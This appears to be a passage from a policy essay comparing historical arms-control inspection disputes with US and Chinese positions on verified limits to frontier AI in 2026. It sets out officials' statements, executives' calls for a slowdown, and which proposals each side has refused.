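
### How much four cases can show

The first two cases show that leading states sometimes propose inspections, but four cases are too few to show how often they refuse them. Even if the four had been chosen at random, two refusals would mean that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. They were not chosen at random, because they are famous for involving a formal proposal, and a leading state that wanted no inspections could often avoid the subject.

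An inspection proposal is also weak evidence that the state making it would have carried it out. American officials expected a refusal in 1955 and, to some extent, in 1987, and the United States backed away from its 1987 proposal when it was not refused.

What each state wanted to hide explains its refusal better than whether it was ahead. The Soviet Union wanted to protect its bomb programme in 1946 and the locations and weakness of its forces in 1955. The United States wanted to protect intelligence sites and contractors in 1987 and biodefence work in 2001. Iraq's resistance to inspectors in the 1990s, when it was far weaker than the United States, fits the same pattern. But this explanation is easy to apply in hindsight, because every state has secrets. A proper test would have to measure, before each state answered, how much it had to hide.

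If the explanation also applies to AI, a state's response to an inspection proposal will depend heavily on what inspectors would see. The United States might accept a count of chips more readily than a search of a laboratory's code, and China might resist visits to its military data centres whether it was ahead or behind.

### American officials on AI controls and the lead over China

The Trump administration rejected international control of AI before the talks of 2026. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert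 "centralized control and global governance of AI".

None of these statements was a reply to an inspection proposal. The same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He meant using AI to check for biological weapons, not checking AI itself. The promise was still surprising, because the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001.

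In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent repeatedly treated keeping the American lead in AI as the priority. During the Beijing summit in May, he said it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

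If Bessent is right that the American lead in AI makes China willing to negotiate, the United States could use that lead to ask for inspections while its position is strong. Bessent concludes instead that the United States must protect the lead. His claim about China's motives is also hard to check, because Beijing was already proposing international rules for AI in 2023 and has its own reasons to fear misuse and loss of control.

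In September, Trump mainly argued against slowing down. On 13 September he said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to "keep it that way", but also that "we could put guardrails" (Mint, *AI to dominate Trump-Xi Jinping talks*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third rejection of AI safety rules in three days. In the same series of posts, he called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX" and said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (MeriTalk, *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*).

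On 24 September, the day of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). American prosecutors might restrain American companies, but their work would give China no evidence of this.

Trump came closest to rejecting transparency itself on 26 September. Asked about AI as he left the White House, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He seems to have been refusing joint development or shared technology. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes both this remark and the sentence before it, in which he said he would "rather not integrate" because the United States was leading by a lot. He did not oppose all disclosure to China, since he had agreed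 to a channel for reporting incidents only days earlier.

Bessent explained the official position more fully in an interview with Axios around the time of the White House Accord. According to El Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة*, he called warnings about existential risk exaggerated and unhelpful and said that the United States could not let China overtake it. He described the incident channel as a way to reduce uncertainty and respond before a problem spread. He also worried that models 80 or 90 per cent as capable as American ones might become available anywhere without safeguards. That is a reason to want some control over Chinese models, but he proposed no limit that would also apply to American ones.

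He took the same position in his speech of 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he presented the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A dialogue can serve both purposes without a cap or inspections.

Reports differ on what Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* also uses "globalist". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* instead quotes "robust regulation". The first wording targets international control, while the second would also cover strict domestic rules. In both versions, he also opposed anything that would "control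 and stifle" the technology, which would presumably include a verified cap.

The next day Trump announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi. The two statements can be reconciled, since an agreement between two governments need not be "globalist", but nobody can tell whether the guardrails are compatible with his objection to control until he describes them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026), he also used the news conference to threaten "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, because China would take them. The new rules on chips also covered data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. For now, the administration is protecting the American lead mainly by denying China computing power.

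### China's objections and its own offers

On 14 September, China's foreign ministry responded to calls for a slowdown from American company executives. The US government had not proposed one. The ministry's spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called for "open and inclusive" development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). His published remarks do not mention inspection.

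ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that many in China saw calls for an AI slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American advantage. The state-backed Global Times called the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "Cold War playbook". The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei has argued that the United States should keep its lead and tighten export controls on China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out. Molotov made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan, and in both cases the country that was behind could reasonably ask whether a limit would keep it there permanently.

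Xi sounded more open to rules than Trump did. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*. His statement does not support Trump's claim that China wanted to leave everything as it was, although China had rejected a slowdown ten days earlier.

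Some influential Chinese experts firmly oppose limits on AI development. Gao Wen sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, though he does not speak for the government. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, he said that "development is paramount". He wanted rules to make systems trustworthy instead of holding back the technology, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

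China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for human control of AI, risk-based testing and an international institution under the United Nations. It also opposed the use of technological monopolies and exclusive groups to hold back other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

These offers suit a state that is behind and wants access to technology and an equal say in the rules. They would not cap training compute or give one state the right to inspect another's data centres. The United States could therefore reject them, as it has rejected global governance in general, without refusing any verified limit.

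### Calls for a slowdown from within the United States

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July, leading figures from the AI developers asked the US government mainly for the means to slow down. Those means would matter only if governments or companies later decided to use them.

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among the leading developers and greater international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. The first two steps could begin without China. The third would require giving China evidence that American companies were slowing down, which evaluators who reported only within the United States would not provide.

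Altman made a more personal appeal, saying that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders asked for more than the executives did, urging Trump and Xi to negotiate an agreement that would pause advanced AI development and prohibit superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar had also announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal regulator set safety rules.

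Bessent replied in the Axios interview that executives who wanted a slowdown should slow down themselves. This is a fair test of their sincerity, but it doesn't address why they asked for coordination. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, just as a state does, and others still build the models it was worried about.

The executives' calls show that people with detailed knowledge of the leading systems see reasons for restraint, but not that the companies would accept foreign inspectors. The leading companies might also benefit from a coordinated slowdown that made it harder for smaller competitors to catch up.

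### Who has refused what

Much of the public argument treats opposition to a slowdown as if it were opposition to verification. The main proposals look quite different when the two are separated:

| Proposal | Made by | Limit on frontier AI? | Foreign inspection? | Response so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of serious AI incidents | US government | No | No | China agreed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese government | No | No | The United States opposes global governance of AI |
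| A slower pace of development | Amodei, with support from Altman and Musk | Yes | Not in the steps described above | Both governments rejected it |
| A pause and a ban on superintelligence | Senator Sanders | Yes | Left to negotiation | Neither government has taken it up |
| A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI | Yes | Yes | No government has adopted it |

In the public record to early December 2026, no government has formally proposed verified limits on frontier AI development. The nearest multilateral statements are much weaker. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits and provided for no inspections.

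Both governments have therefore refused the limit the executives suggested. Neither has publicly rejected mutual inspection of frontier AI, because neither has received a formal offer. Trump's remark about not opening up suggests he would refuse inspection. Bessent's statement that the United States could not pause because China would not leaves slightly more room for agreement, since a verified Chinese pause would remove the obstacle he named. China has not said how it would respond to a limit that bound both countries equally.

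A formal offer would require each government to explain which terms it objected to. In the autumn of 1946, the Soviet Union added inspection to its proposal after one of its advisers warned that the country appeared to oppose verification. The change did not produce an agreement, but it gave other governments a specific Soviet position on inspection to test.
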